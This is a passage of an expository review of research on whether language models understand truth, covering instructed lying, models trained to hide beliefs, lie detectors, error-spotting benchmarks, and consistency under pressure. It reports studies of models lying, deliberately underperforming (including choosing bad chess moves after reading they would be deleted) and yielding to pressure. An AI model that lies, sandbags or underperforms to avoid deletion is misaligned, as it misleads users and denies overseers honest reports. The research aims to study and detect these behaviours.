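A weakness of the study is that some questions are about what a person ought to do. The "true" option for these is the one the question writers consider right, so avoiding it may only mean avoiding the socially approved answer.

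### What the models write before they lie

Morales and colleagues were mainly interested in how much reasoning the models wrote before answering. They expected lying to take more reasoning than telling the truth, because people take longer to lie. All three models wrote less reasoning as truth-tellers than as liars: 10% fewer tokens for Gemma, 51% fewer for GPT-OSS and 68% fewer for Qwen. Gemma wrote no reasoning on 28% of its runs as a truth-teller and 6% of its runs as a liar.

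This fits the idea that a liar has to find the true answer and then hold it back, but the results for the indifferent role complicate that explanation. Morales and colleagues predicted that this role would take the least reasoning, since a bullshitter doesn't need to find the truth. But all three models wrote more in that role than as truth-tellers, and Qwen wrote 29% more than it did as a liar. The extra tokens may come from working out what an unfamiliar role requires, or from overcoming the models' training to be honest. Longer reasoning alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is suppressing the truth.

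The text the models wrote is more informative. In one passage, GPT-OSS writes that the correct answer is D and that a liar must avoid D, then chooses among the other three options. In another, Qwen writes that the "most plausible-sounding but incorrect" option makes a better lie. These are individual examples, and nobody counted how common such passages were.

An older experiment provides some evidence that finding the truth first helps a model lie when asked to. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to lie in answer to questions that it got right when asked plainly. A simple instruction such as "Lie when answering the following question" often worked, but not very reliably. GPT-3.5 lied considerably more often when it was also given examples in which a speaker first thinks that the capital of Spain is Madrid, recalls that he is supposed to lie,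 and says Berlin. The examples also reminded the model of the instruction, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Does the model just pick an unlikely answer?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that the model does not use a concept of truth. On this view, the word "lie" simply makes the model choose an answer that rarely follows the question in its training text. "Canberra" is the usual answer to a question about Australia's capital, so a model that avoids usual answers will avoid the true one.

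The simplest form of this explanation predicts bizarre answers, since the least likely continuations of a question are nonsense. Pacchiardi and colleagues found instead that lies were almost always plausible. When they asked who developed Windows 95, for example, the models named a company other than Microsoft. A more careful sceptic would say that the model picks the second most common answer. That answer will usually be both plausible and false, so the plausibility of the lies doesn't rule out this version of the explanation.

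Invented facts are a better test. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote questions about things, such as fictional characters, that could not have appeared in the models' training data, and gave the correct answers in the prompt. The models still lied very reliably when asked to, so they were not just avoiding answers that were familiar from training.

A model could still use an even simpler trick and avoid whatever answer appears in the prompt. An experimenter could rule this out with a prompt that contains two answers. Suppose that in an invented town, an old poster lists the ferry's departure time as noon, while the current timetable lists it as ten. If the model is told to lie about the departure time and can choose only noon or ten, it should answer noon. In a second version, the two times are swapped, so it should answer ten. Each version mentions noon and ten once, so only a model that uses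 the information about which source is correct will lie reliably in both.

The sceptic may also suspect that the model just makes its answer sound opposite, for example by changing "yes" to "no" or adding "not". The experimenter can ask whether the ferry leaves before eleven in half the trials and after eleven in the other half, so that the false answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". A model that always said "no" would then give the false answer only half the time. A model that worked out the true reply and reversed it would pass, but this is hardly a rival explanation, because the model would first have to find the true reply.

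To test whether a model can lie selectively, Pacchiardi and colleagues took 100 general knowledge questions on six topics and told the model to lie about only one topic. They confirmed that its lies depended on the topic. If the instruction to lie had made the model worse at answering questions generally, its answers on the other topics would have got worse too.

### What happens inside a small model

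*Can LLMs Lie?* looked for the true answer inside a model while it was lying. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer one can read off the word it would predict if processing stopped there. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to lie about the capital of Australia in one word. As it processed the end of the question, the late layers predicted "Canberra". At the next few positions, which contain the formatting before the reply, candidates such as "Sydney" and "Perth" appeared. The model then answered "Melbourne".

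The researchers also disabled attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. When they disabled the 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads that contributed most to lying, false answers fell to roughly the rate at which the model made mistakes without being told to lie. In another example, the model had described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads disabled, it described him as the founder of Amazon, although the prompt still asked for an untruthful answer.

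This is fairly good evidence that the true answer is still available inside the model while it produces the false one. It also counts against the view that the model lies by picking a random or very unlikely answer. But the disabled heads may simply carry the instruction to lie, in which case the model would answer as usual without them. The experiment would then show that the model has a usual answer and departs from it on request, but not that it treats the usual answer as true.

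The ferry test can't settle this either. A model can pass every test described so far by reliably avoiding what it would normally say, which is roughly what human liars do. But if its normal answer is only what its trainers would have approved, it would lie by avoiding the approved answer. Instructed lying is therefore good evidence that a model can tell its true answers from false ones, but much weaker evidence that it distinguishes truth from approval.

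### A lie or a learned reflex?

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly used prompts to make models lie. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can presumably still answer whatever it could answer before. Additional training does change the weights. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it might be lying, but it might also have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence automatically without any sense that it is false, and its reply would be the same in all three cases.

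In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that researchers have often ignored this problem. They wanted to test lie detectors, and a detector hasn't failed if it misses a "lie" that the model believed. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found only limited evidence that the models' beliefs contradicted what they said.

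Their own work included both lies produced by prompts and lies produced by training. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions, after removing those with incorrect or ambiguous answers. They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly when asked neutrally. They then paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and one of 64 that encouraged lying. The lying prompts applied pressure, assigned a role or simply told the model to lie. About 5,000 examples remained in the evaluation set. The study covered 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (internal numbers).

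The neutral question matters more here than it did for Morales and colleagues. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so there is no chance rate to compare with, and a model that knows nothing will give false answers nearly all the time. Keeping only the questions that the model can answer makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for its false answers. But, as Cooney and colleagues point out, a role-playing prompt might still lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely for the length of the conversation.

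One of their detectors gives some indirect evidence that the prompted lies were deliberate. Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read each exchange, including any written reasoning but not the instruction to lie, and judged whether the model was lying. Its score was the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared (balanced accuracy), so guessing would score 50%. It scored 98% or 99% on several of the most capable models, but only 53% on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro could presumably have answered most of the trivia questions in both cases, so it must have relied mainly on the reasoning to detect lies. Some of that reasoning may have just mentioned an instruction to lie, which would show that the lie was deliberate but reveal little about how the model found a false answer.

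To study lies produced by training, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that each concealed something. Some acted on the assumption that the user was a woman, and others that the user was a man, but they denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers first checked that the models' reasoning stated the hidden belief. However, they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the models could have just been repeating a learned pattern.

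They therefore looked for the belief in tasks unlike those used in training. In one, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about enjoying a trip to a bakery. Some French words have different endings for male and female speakers, so the translation shows which gender the model assumes. The models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the intended gender in 60% of such tasks, and those built on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. A model could often give an acceptable answer without using the belief, so perfect scores were not to be expected. In an earlier researcher's version, the model meant to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

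A memorised denial wouldn't produce the right endings in French, so these results make a pure reflex less likely. They don't remove the difficulty completely, because researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if its contrary belief shows in at least one setting.

The warning about reflexes applies most to models that learn particular false sentences. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained models to give true answers under the label "Assistant 1" and false ones under the label "Assistant 2". As Assistant 2, the models also lied in response to questions that had not appeared in this training. They could not have memorised those lies, and they must have used something they already knew to give reliably wrong answers.

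### Unrelated questions after a lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that lying affected what a model said next. After each answer, they asked the model the same 48 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some were about lying, some were about facts, and others were close to nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. They trained a simple classifier on GPT-3.5's answers to these questions, and it could tell almost perfectly whether GPT-3.5 had just lied about a new topic. It also worked on several other models, though less consistently.

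When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answer with an incorrect one, the classifier still rated a lie as unlikely. So the models behaved differently after a lie than after a false statement inserted by someone else. This doesn't show that they recognised their own lies, because the classifier's rating also closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. The classifier may have been detecting that the model was likely to keep lying. Cooney and colleagues later tried a version of the method on their trained models, where it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

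### Making mistakes on purpose

Models are poor at making believable mistakes on request, though we might expect a model that can tell true answers from false ones to be able to do so. Teachers in training could use this ability to practise on a simulated pupil who gets some questions wrong.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with a reading test for Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds. The prompt told models to answer as a typical pupil would and warned that the pupil might not always be correct. The simulated pupils got nearly all the questions right, compared with 69% for real pupils. Even random guessing, which got 38% right, produced a spread of scores closer to the real pupils' than the simulated pupils did.

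On a literal reading, the models arguably followed the instructions, since a pupil who "may not always" be correct can still get everything right. Besides giving false answers, a model imitating a typical pupil has to know which questions children find hard, how often they get them wrong and what they say instead. Many adults who understand truth would do badly at this task.

A study of misconceptions is more troubling. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. A model can lie about this sum by giving any answer except 5/6, but to simulate the pupil it has to answer 2/5, and then 2/9 when asked for 1/4 + 1/5. It also has to keep making the mistake until the teacher says something that would correct the pupil's misconception.

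*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested this last requirement. After a simulated pupil made a mistake, the experimenters either told it only that the answer was wrong or gave it an explanation. The explanation addressed either the pupil's own misconception or a different one, and only the first kind should reliably correct a pupil. The models tended to drop the misconception after any sign of correction and work out the correct answer. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that simulating a pupil is difficult because developers train models to be capable and to correct themselves, while a good simulation has to stay within what the pupil knows.

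When these models fail, they return to the correct answer when they should stay away from it. A model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would drift towards chance instead. These models seem to lack control over how they use the distinction. That still counts against them to some extent, because having the concept of truth includes being able to use it. A person who understood both fractions and the pupil's mistake could keep the two apart for a whole lesson.

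More detailed instructions can make a model's errors more realistic. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that compared GPT-4's programming errors with students' errors. GPT-4's errors were unrealistic until the researchers told it which errors were common and how often students made them. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trains each simulator on one real learner's past answers, which addresses the lack of information about individual pupils.

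Cooney and colleagues also trained a model to solve maths problems correctly in other languages but deliberately get all except the easiest ones wrong in English. They created its training examples using instructions to give an expert solution in the reasoning, followed by the most plausible mistake. On new maths questions, including some disguised as ordinary word puzzles, the resulting models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. Ignorance of mathematics can't easily explain mistakes that depend on the language of the question. But this task is easier than simulating a pupil, because the model can make any plausible mistake and never has to stick to one false belief.

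## Can models pick out the false part of a statement?

A model told to lie only has to judge whole answers. Most claims that people want checked have several parts, and often only one of them is wrong. Suppose someone says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, is made mostly of iron, dates from 1925 and was built by Gustave Eiffel's company. A model that guessed would correctly call this claim false half the time, but it would pick out the date as the false part only 25% of the time.

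Naming the false part also requires some grasp of how the truth of a whole claim depends on its parts. A claim that joins its parts with "and" is true only if every part is true, so the wrong date makes the whole claim false even though the other three parts are true. A model that detected only that something was wrong could still answer "false", but it would have no reason to pick the date instead of the iron. If the parts are joined with "or", one false part doesn't make the claim false, so "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris or was finished in 1925" is true despite containing the same wrong date.

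### What counts as the false part

In "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and was finished in 1925", the obvious correction is to change 1925 to 1889. But we can correct "Sydney is the capital of Australia" either by replacing Sydney with Canberra or by changing "the capital" to "the largest city". Neither "Sydney" nor "the capital of Australia" makes a claim on its own, so only the combination is false. Which part to change depends on what the speaker was trying to say. The city is wrong if someone had asked for the capital of Australia, but the description is wrong if a travel guide is describing Sydney. An experimenter who accepted only "Sydney" as the false part would mark a model wrong for changing the description, even if the model understood why the sentence was false.

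Many studies compare the words a model marks with the words that people marked. A common measure is intersection over union:

overlap = characters marked by both ÷ characters marked by either

If people mark "1925" and the model marks "in 1925", the overlap is 4 of 7 characters, or 0.57. If the model marks "was finished in 1925", the overlap drops to 4 of 20, or 0.20, although the model may have noticed the same mistake. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test error detectors, points out that such results depend on where annotators draw the boundaries and how the overlap is measured.

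Another method is to ask the model for the smallest edit that makes the sentence true. Both repairs of the Sydney sentence would count, but so would "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", which doesn't show whether the city or the description was wrong. An experimenter could avoid this by requiring the corrected sentence to answer the original question.

### False words in generated text

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, an open competition to build systems that mark the false words in answers from 38 language models. The organisers wrote questions about Wikipedia pages in 14 languages and selected answers that seemed to contain mistakes. At least three people then checked each answer against Wikipedia and marked the fewest characters that needed changing or deleting to make it correct, so the competition combined the two scoring methods.

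The best system for English reached an average overlap of 0.65, and the best scores in other languages ranged from 0.53 for Spanish to 0.78 for Italian. The annotators often disagreed with each other too, and their agreement in English was only 0.49 on a similar measure. The two English figures aren't directly comparable, because the organisers scored systems against the majority's marks, and English had more annotators, which lowers agreement. But a system can lose many points over where a mistake begins and ends, which people also disagree about.

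Just over half of the submissions looked up reference material before judging the answer. A randomly chosen submission that did had a 70% chance of beating one that didn't. Teams chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but a small test reported in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) also found that supplying knowledge helped. The system in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), which came first in five languages, retrieved the relevant facts, identified what was wrong, and then worked out which words to mark. Many failures at this task therefore probably occur because the model doesn't know the facts.

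The competition's successors have changed the task. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on scientific text. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on marking errors in image descriptions, where the best systems averaged an overlap of 0.51. That task also requires interpreting the picture, so the lower score doesn't mean that systems got worse at finding false words. Some test items contain errors that people inserted deliberately, and annotators agreed more about these.

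*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 examples from six datasets, including summaries, translations and biographies, and gives detectors a reference text for each. GPT-5-mini, a small model, had an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1 for picking out sentences with unsupported content, but only 0.50 for picking out the exact words. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the unsupported text and marks little else. When the researchers turned off the model's reasoning, its score for exact words fell to 0.43.

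Huang and Lane suggest that many of these errors concern where the false part starts and ends, since GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75% of the passages that people had marked. This count is generous, because when the model marked too much, it went 23 words too far on average, and marking a whole sentence around "1925" doesn't identify the date as the error. On the other hand, GPT-5-mini may have been right to leave some passages unmarked. Another model, GPT-5.4, attributed 64% of the passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely to mistakes by the human annotators. Nobody verified those judgements, but if they are right, GPT-5-mini completely overlooked only about one real error in ten.

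Models do better on simple mistakes in short texts. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 detected more than 90% of wrong entities, such as names, in answers to questions, but generally only 70% to 85% of wrong relations between entities. They were also worse at detecting wrong entities in longer summaries.

### The first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the models of the time struggled to find mistakes in worked solutions, even when the mistakes were unambiguous. The models were much better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

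*ProcessBench* (2024) is a stricter test of whether models can detect errors. A model reads a maths problem with a step-by-step solution, and must identify the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. The task covers only the earliest error because it is often unclear whether the steps after it should count as wrong. For example, a pupil who calculates that 6 × 7 = 44 and then adds 1 to get 45 has added correctly but reached the wrong answer.

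*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, explains how to score it. If a model's accuracy is *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on correct ones, then:

F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

A model that approved everything would get an F1 of 0, as would the four-year-olds who called every statement true.

According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, and the best openly available model in the original tests roughly matched GPT-4o but did worse than o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

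A model might miss an error because it can't solve the problem. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this by giving models a correct reference solution. In another condition, the model first used the reference to correct the pupil's solution, then compared the corrected version with the original to find the first error. The table shows how often models correctly named the step with the first error in 1,002 flawed solutions to school-level problems.

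| Model | Pupil's solution only | With reference solution | With corrected pupil's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Random guessing | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama did far better than chance and improved when given the reference answer, so missing knowledge explains some of their failures. But even with the reference, they missed more than a third of the pupils' mistakes. On harder problems, GPT-4o found the right step 39% of the time without the reference and 44% with it, compared with about 10% for guessing. A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the pupil's mistake.

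Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve maths problems, did worse with help. In one example, its corrected solution kept the pupil's wrong step and introduced new errors later to make the final answer match the reference. The model could do that step correctly when it solved the problem on its own, so it evidently had the knowledge, but it was working towards the expected answer instead of checking whether each step was true.

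We should be careful about drawing strong conclusions from the other scores, because small lapses add up. Suppose a model judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent. It will get through seven steps without a lapse 70% of the time, but through 13 steps, about the average for the harder solutions, only 51% of the time. A model could therefore score fairly badly even if it understood that one wrong step spoils a solution.

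Tyen and colleagues' 2023 finding held in a milder form for GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which found errors much more often than chance but less reliably than they solved problems. The result for o1-mini suggests that models trained to reason are better at finding errors, so the 2023 finding is a poor guide to current models.

### Questions that assume something false

A falsehood is easier to miss when it is the premise of a question. Someone who asks "How many people worked on the Eiffel Tower before it was finished in 1925?" treats the date as settled. A good reply has to reject the date, even though the question is about the number of workers.

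Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions at five levels of insistence, from neutrally asking whether the claim was true to demanding an article supporting it with citations. Averaged over all five levels, models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims. At the most insistent level, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. The claims were the same at every level, so missing knowledge can't explain why models accepted more false ones as the wording became more insistent.

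The two highest levels are hard to interpret because they require the model to write something in favour of the claim. A model that complies may be helping the user argue for the claim without treating it as true. But that doesn't explain all of the responses. The researchers read 240 that supported false claims, and in about 12% of them the model had made up evidence.

Reasoning helped the models challenge false claims, but part of the improvement may come from their disagreeing more often, even with true claims. For Qwen 3 8B, reasoning raised accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% and lowered it on true claims from 77% to 70%.

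*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a 2026 audit of a small model that runs on a user's own device, tested whether the model objected to ordinary questions as well as to ones with a false premise. The model made up an answer to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, such as questions about things that don't exist. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions, so it was rarely cautious about anything. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Llama families, made up answers about 26% and 13% of the time, so small models can do better.

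*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) separates knowledge from wording more directly by testing Minerva-7B, another small model, on 25 facts, each paired with a falsehood worded in five ways. Minerva was wrong on 18 of the 25 facts under the wording labelled "presupposed falsehood", but on only 3 under "false premise". It also correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. Since both conditions used the same facts, most of the 18 errors must have come from the wording.

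A question can also rest on a mistaken assumption without saying anything false. Suppose someone asks how to extract the last three characters of a file name when they want to know the file's type. The request makes sense, but the method will fail for files ending in ".jpeg". *XYBench* (2026) tests such assumptions about how to solve a problem, and notes that checking whether statements are true would not reveal them. A model that fails this test may be a poor adviser, but the failure is weak evidence about its concept of truth.

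### Errors in the model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected an error in a user's message but carried on past the same error in their own answer. Across 14 open models that didn't reason before answering, this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, which roughly means that they corrected errors two thirds less often when the errors were their own. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

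Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models must already have been able to recognise most of these errors. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that their training data contained too few examples of writers stopping to correct a mistake. Finished documents rarely include such corrections because writers usually remove their mistakes before sharing the text.

Adding "Wait" straight after an answer also hints that the answer may be wrong, so an experimenter should add it after correct answers too and count how many the model then gets wrong. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that tried to correct themselves sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. It proposes that a model should review its work in a new session, where the text looks like someone else's.

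The blind spot matters for Davidson's test, in which a speaker has to recognise that an earlier belief was false. These models could often do this when prompted, but rarely did so on their own. A person who noticed their mistakes only when someone said "wait" would still have the concept of truth, though they might not use it much.

### Why a model misses an error

When a model fails to find the false part of a claim, it may lack the relevant fact, misread the text, or not understand how one false part affects the truth of the whole claim. Only the last would be direct evidence that it lacks the concept of truth.

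An experimenter can rule out missing knowledge by giving the model the facts first, as Srivatsa and colleagues did. Invented facts, like those used in the tests of lying, are better still. Suppose a harbour notice says that the ferry leaves at ten from the north pier, takes 40 minutes, and carries geese free of charge. The experimenter then shows the model a claim that repeats all of this but gives the departure time as noon. A model that just marks whatever sounds odd will choose the detail about geese instead of the false departure time.

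The experimenter can check for careless reading by asking about the four parts one at a time, then hiding the same claim in a page of other text. If the model does well with the separate questions but badly with the page, it has probably lost track of the text. The results for wrong entities in summaries suggest this often happens.

The remaining possibility is that the model judges every part correctly and still gets the whole wrong. None of the studies above isolates this cause, so they provide little evidence that models have a weak grasp of compound claims. To test it, the experimenter could keep the harbour notice in view and join the four parts first with "and" and then with "or". The wrong departure time makes the "and" claim false but leaves the "or" claim true. The experimenter could also test the claim that exactly one of the four parts is wrong, which is true until the experimenter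 changes the pier as well.

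## Do a model's answers hold up under questioning?

Suppose a model has read the harbour notice and says that the day's only ferry leaves at ten. A passenger asks whether it leaves before noon, and whether someone who arrives at eleven can catch it. If the model says yes to both, its three answers can't all be true. The passenger then says, without giving a reason, "I'm sure it leaves at noon," and the model has to keep its answer or give it up.

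The passenger's questions test logical consistency, which means giving answers that can all be true together, including answers to reworded, negated and implied questions. His remark tests steadfastness, which means changing an answer in response to evidence but not pressure.

How a model responds when someone points out a contradiction in its answers is more informative than whether the answers are consistent. A speaker who has the concept of truth will conclude that at least one of the answers is false and try to find out which. People who understand truth often contradict themselves, so a few inconsistent answers don't show that a model lacks the concept. Consistency isn't proof of understanding either, since a timetable full of invented times can be consistent.

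### Stubborn and pliable models

A stubborn model that never changed its answers would pass every test in which a user merely insisted. A pliable model that accepted every correction would pass every test in which the user had good evidence. Neither would need to consider whether anything was true. An experimenter can catch both by running the two kinds of test and subtracting:

discrimination = share of answers changed for good evidence − share changed for mere insistence

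The stubborn model (0 − 0) and the pliable model (100 − 100) both score zero. A model scores above zero only if it changes its answers more in response to evidence than to insistence.

Researchers disagree about when a model should change its answer. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), it should do so only when it has made a mistake. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. Their standard is fairer. Suppose a model gives a passenger the correct departure time, and the passenger then shows it an official timetable that contains a misprint. The model should probably accept the printed time, which is a good response to the evidence even though it makes the answer wrong.

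*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how eight models handle moral questions, argues that models should respond to the strength of reasons and not to who gives them or how many people agree. That can't be quite right for factual questions, because who makes a claim and how many people agree can be evidence that it is true. A harbour master's word about a ferry is better evidence than a tourist's, and the word of two people who have checked independently is better evidence than the word of one.

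### Measuring inconsistency

An experimenter can ask a model how probable a claim is, or put a yes-or-no question many times and count the share of yeses. Call the result P(p) for the claim and P(not p) for its negation. The two should add up to 1, so a simple measure is how far they miss:

inconsistency = |P(p) + P(not p) − 1|

If a model gives 0.9 to "The ferry leaves before noon" and 0.4 to "The ferry does not leave before noon", the sum is 1.3 and the inconsistency is 0.3.

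Someone with these probabilities would think 90p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the ferry leaves before noon, and 40p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.30 and exactly one of them pays, so someone who buys both loses 30p whatever the ferry does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books to test models' probabilities for future events, both across separate chats and within a single chat. The single-chat test is easier, because the model has its earlier answers in context and can make the later ones fit.

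*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that if the measure counts only the amount by which the two probabilities sum to more than 1, a model can get a perfect score by committing to nothing. For example, a model that gives 0.1 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation gets a perfect score, although the sum is only 0.2. Measuring the distance from 1 in either direction penalises that model, but not one that answers 0.5 to everything. A low inconsistency score therefore means little unless the model also commits to some answers.

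### How consistent current models are

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short first-person stories. In some runs they asked whether the action was wrong, and in others whether it was acceptable. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of these questions for each story. When nobody had challenged the model's verdict, the percentages of yes answers to the two questions added up to within 6.6 percentage points of 100%. That is fairly good, but it is an average, so too many yeses about some stories could cancel out too few about others.

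Pressure made the answers less consistent. When a user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict, the sum for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 26.4 points towards "no". The model became too likely to answer "no" both when asked whether an action was wrong and when asked whether it was acceptable. If only one of these questions had been used, part of the shift would have looked like a change of opinion.

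The best evidence on whether models' answers stay consistent under rewording and implication comes from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in March 2025. Larger models more often gave consistent answers to its repeated and indirect neutral questions. Smolin and Wilder's later comparison of strong and weak models supports this finding. The contradictions of early chatbots are therefore weak evidence about current systems.

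Models do very badly by stricter standards. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities for single statements and their conditional probabilities satisfied four inequalities at once, and at most 0.206% of cases did. But it used a probe to read the probabilities from the models' internal activity, so the probe may have caused some of the failures. People would probably fail such a test most of the time too.

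### The same question, asked many times

A model can contradict itself even when the question stays the same. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a researcher can ask a question in ten separate conversations and get ten different answers.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, questioned models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When they asked Qwen3 about Uyghurs, it usually said false things but occasionally gave true answers, which included specific facts that a model could hardly have guessed. Qwen3 had evidently learned these facts, but its training made it unlikely to state them.

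The researchers chose the questions by having GPT-5.2 generate 960, sampling five answers to each from Qwen3 32B, and keeping the 100 with the least accurate answers. They also preferred questions that got a mixture of true and false answers to ones that the model always refused. The results show that a model can have the true answer and usually give a false one, but because of this selection they don't show how often such models say false things about Chinese politics.

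Qwen3 is therefore a real case in which the neutral answer is a poor guide to belief, because these questions put no pressure on it to say anything false. Ren and colleagues' method would record either a sincere mistake or no belief, depending on which answers Qwen3 happened to give.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) suggests treating a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, a description that fits Qwen3 quite well. It then proposes measuring an answer's credibility by how consistently the model gives it in different contexts. For a censored question, that measure could easily favour the false answer, since the model gives it most often.

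### Changing the answer under pressure

MASK tests whether a model changes its answer when it has a reason to answer falsely. Each example includes a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In one conversation, the model answers neutral questions about the claim. In another, a human-written prompt makes a false answer useful, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. Software then compares the two answers. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that mentioned new evidence, because those could lead a model to sincerely change its mind.

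The study tested 30 models. None of the models with individually reported results was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the rest, the model lied, evaded the question or had no settled belief about it. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models are old, so the figures shouldn't be taken to describe current ones.

The models clearly lacked steadfastness. Their neutral answers stayed the same from one question to the next but changed when a role called for something else. GPT-4o also usually admitted its lies after the researchers tried to take it out of its role. This counts against the models' honesty, but it is some evidence that they could tell the true answer from the one they gave.

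### Asking a model whether it lied

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) studied such admissions on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of openly available models in 12 settings, some taken from MASK. In one of the other settings, a model chose bad chess moves after reading that it would be deleted if its rating was too high. In another, a model picked a wrong answer that had a star printed beside it, then justified its choice without mentioning the star.

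The researchers recorded each model's neutral answer, applied pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the possible contradictions, and about a quarter of the labels changed, with the changes concentrated in the sycophancy settings. A model that is unsure of an answer may give a different one the second time for no particular reason. If the new answer happens to match the user's opinion, the change looks like deference.

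They then asked models "Did you lie?" and measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, so it could recognise nearly all of its lies. Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models did little better than guessing.

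All the models did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied. Hopkins and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. A model playing a role may stay in character when someone addresses it directly. A model may also have no access to the cause of its own answer. Whatever made it pick the starred option may not affect the explanation it writes, so it could deny following the star without concealing anything, whereas a judge reading the transcript can see the star.

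Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap. In the simplest version, the model had to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter but could write out its reasons when it judged the transcript. A second pair of prompts allowed reasoning in both cases but asked for a letter in one and a score from 1 to 100 in the other.

Casademunt and colleagues found a similar gap in their censored models. A model judged its own answer almost as well as an uncensored model did when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The third-person results are better evidence of whether a model understands truth, because a speaker can recognise a falsehood without being willing to admit it.

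Admissions are hard to interpret unless the experimenter also counts false admissions. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do worse at maths unless the prompt contained a password. They then had the model write the user's next message. In these messages, the user called the solution wrong after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. The model could apparently distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones somewhat, but much less well than one would think from the 77% alone.

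### "Are you sure?"

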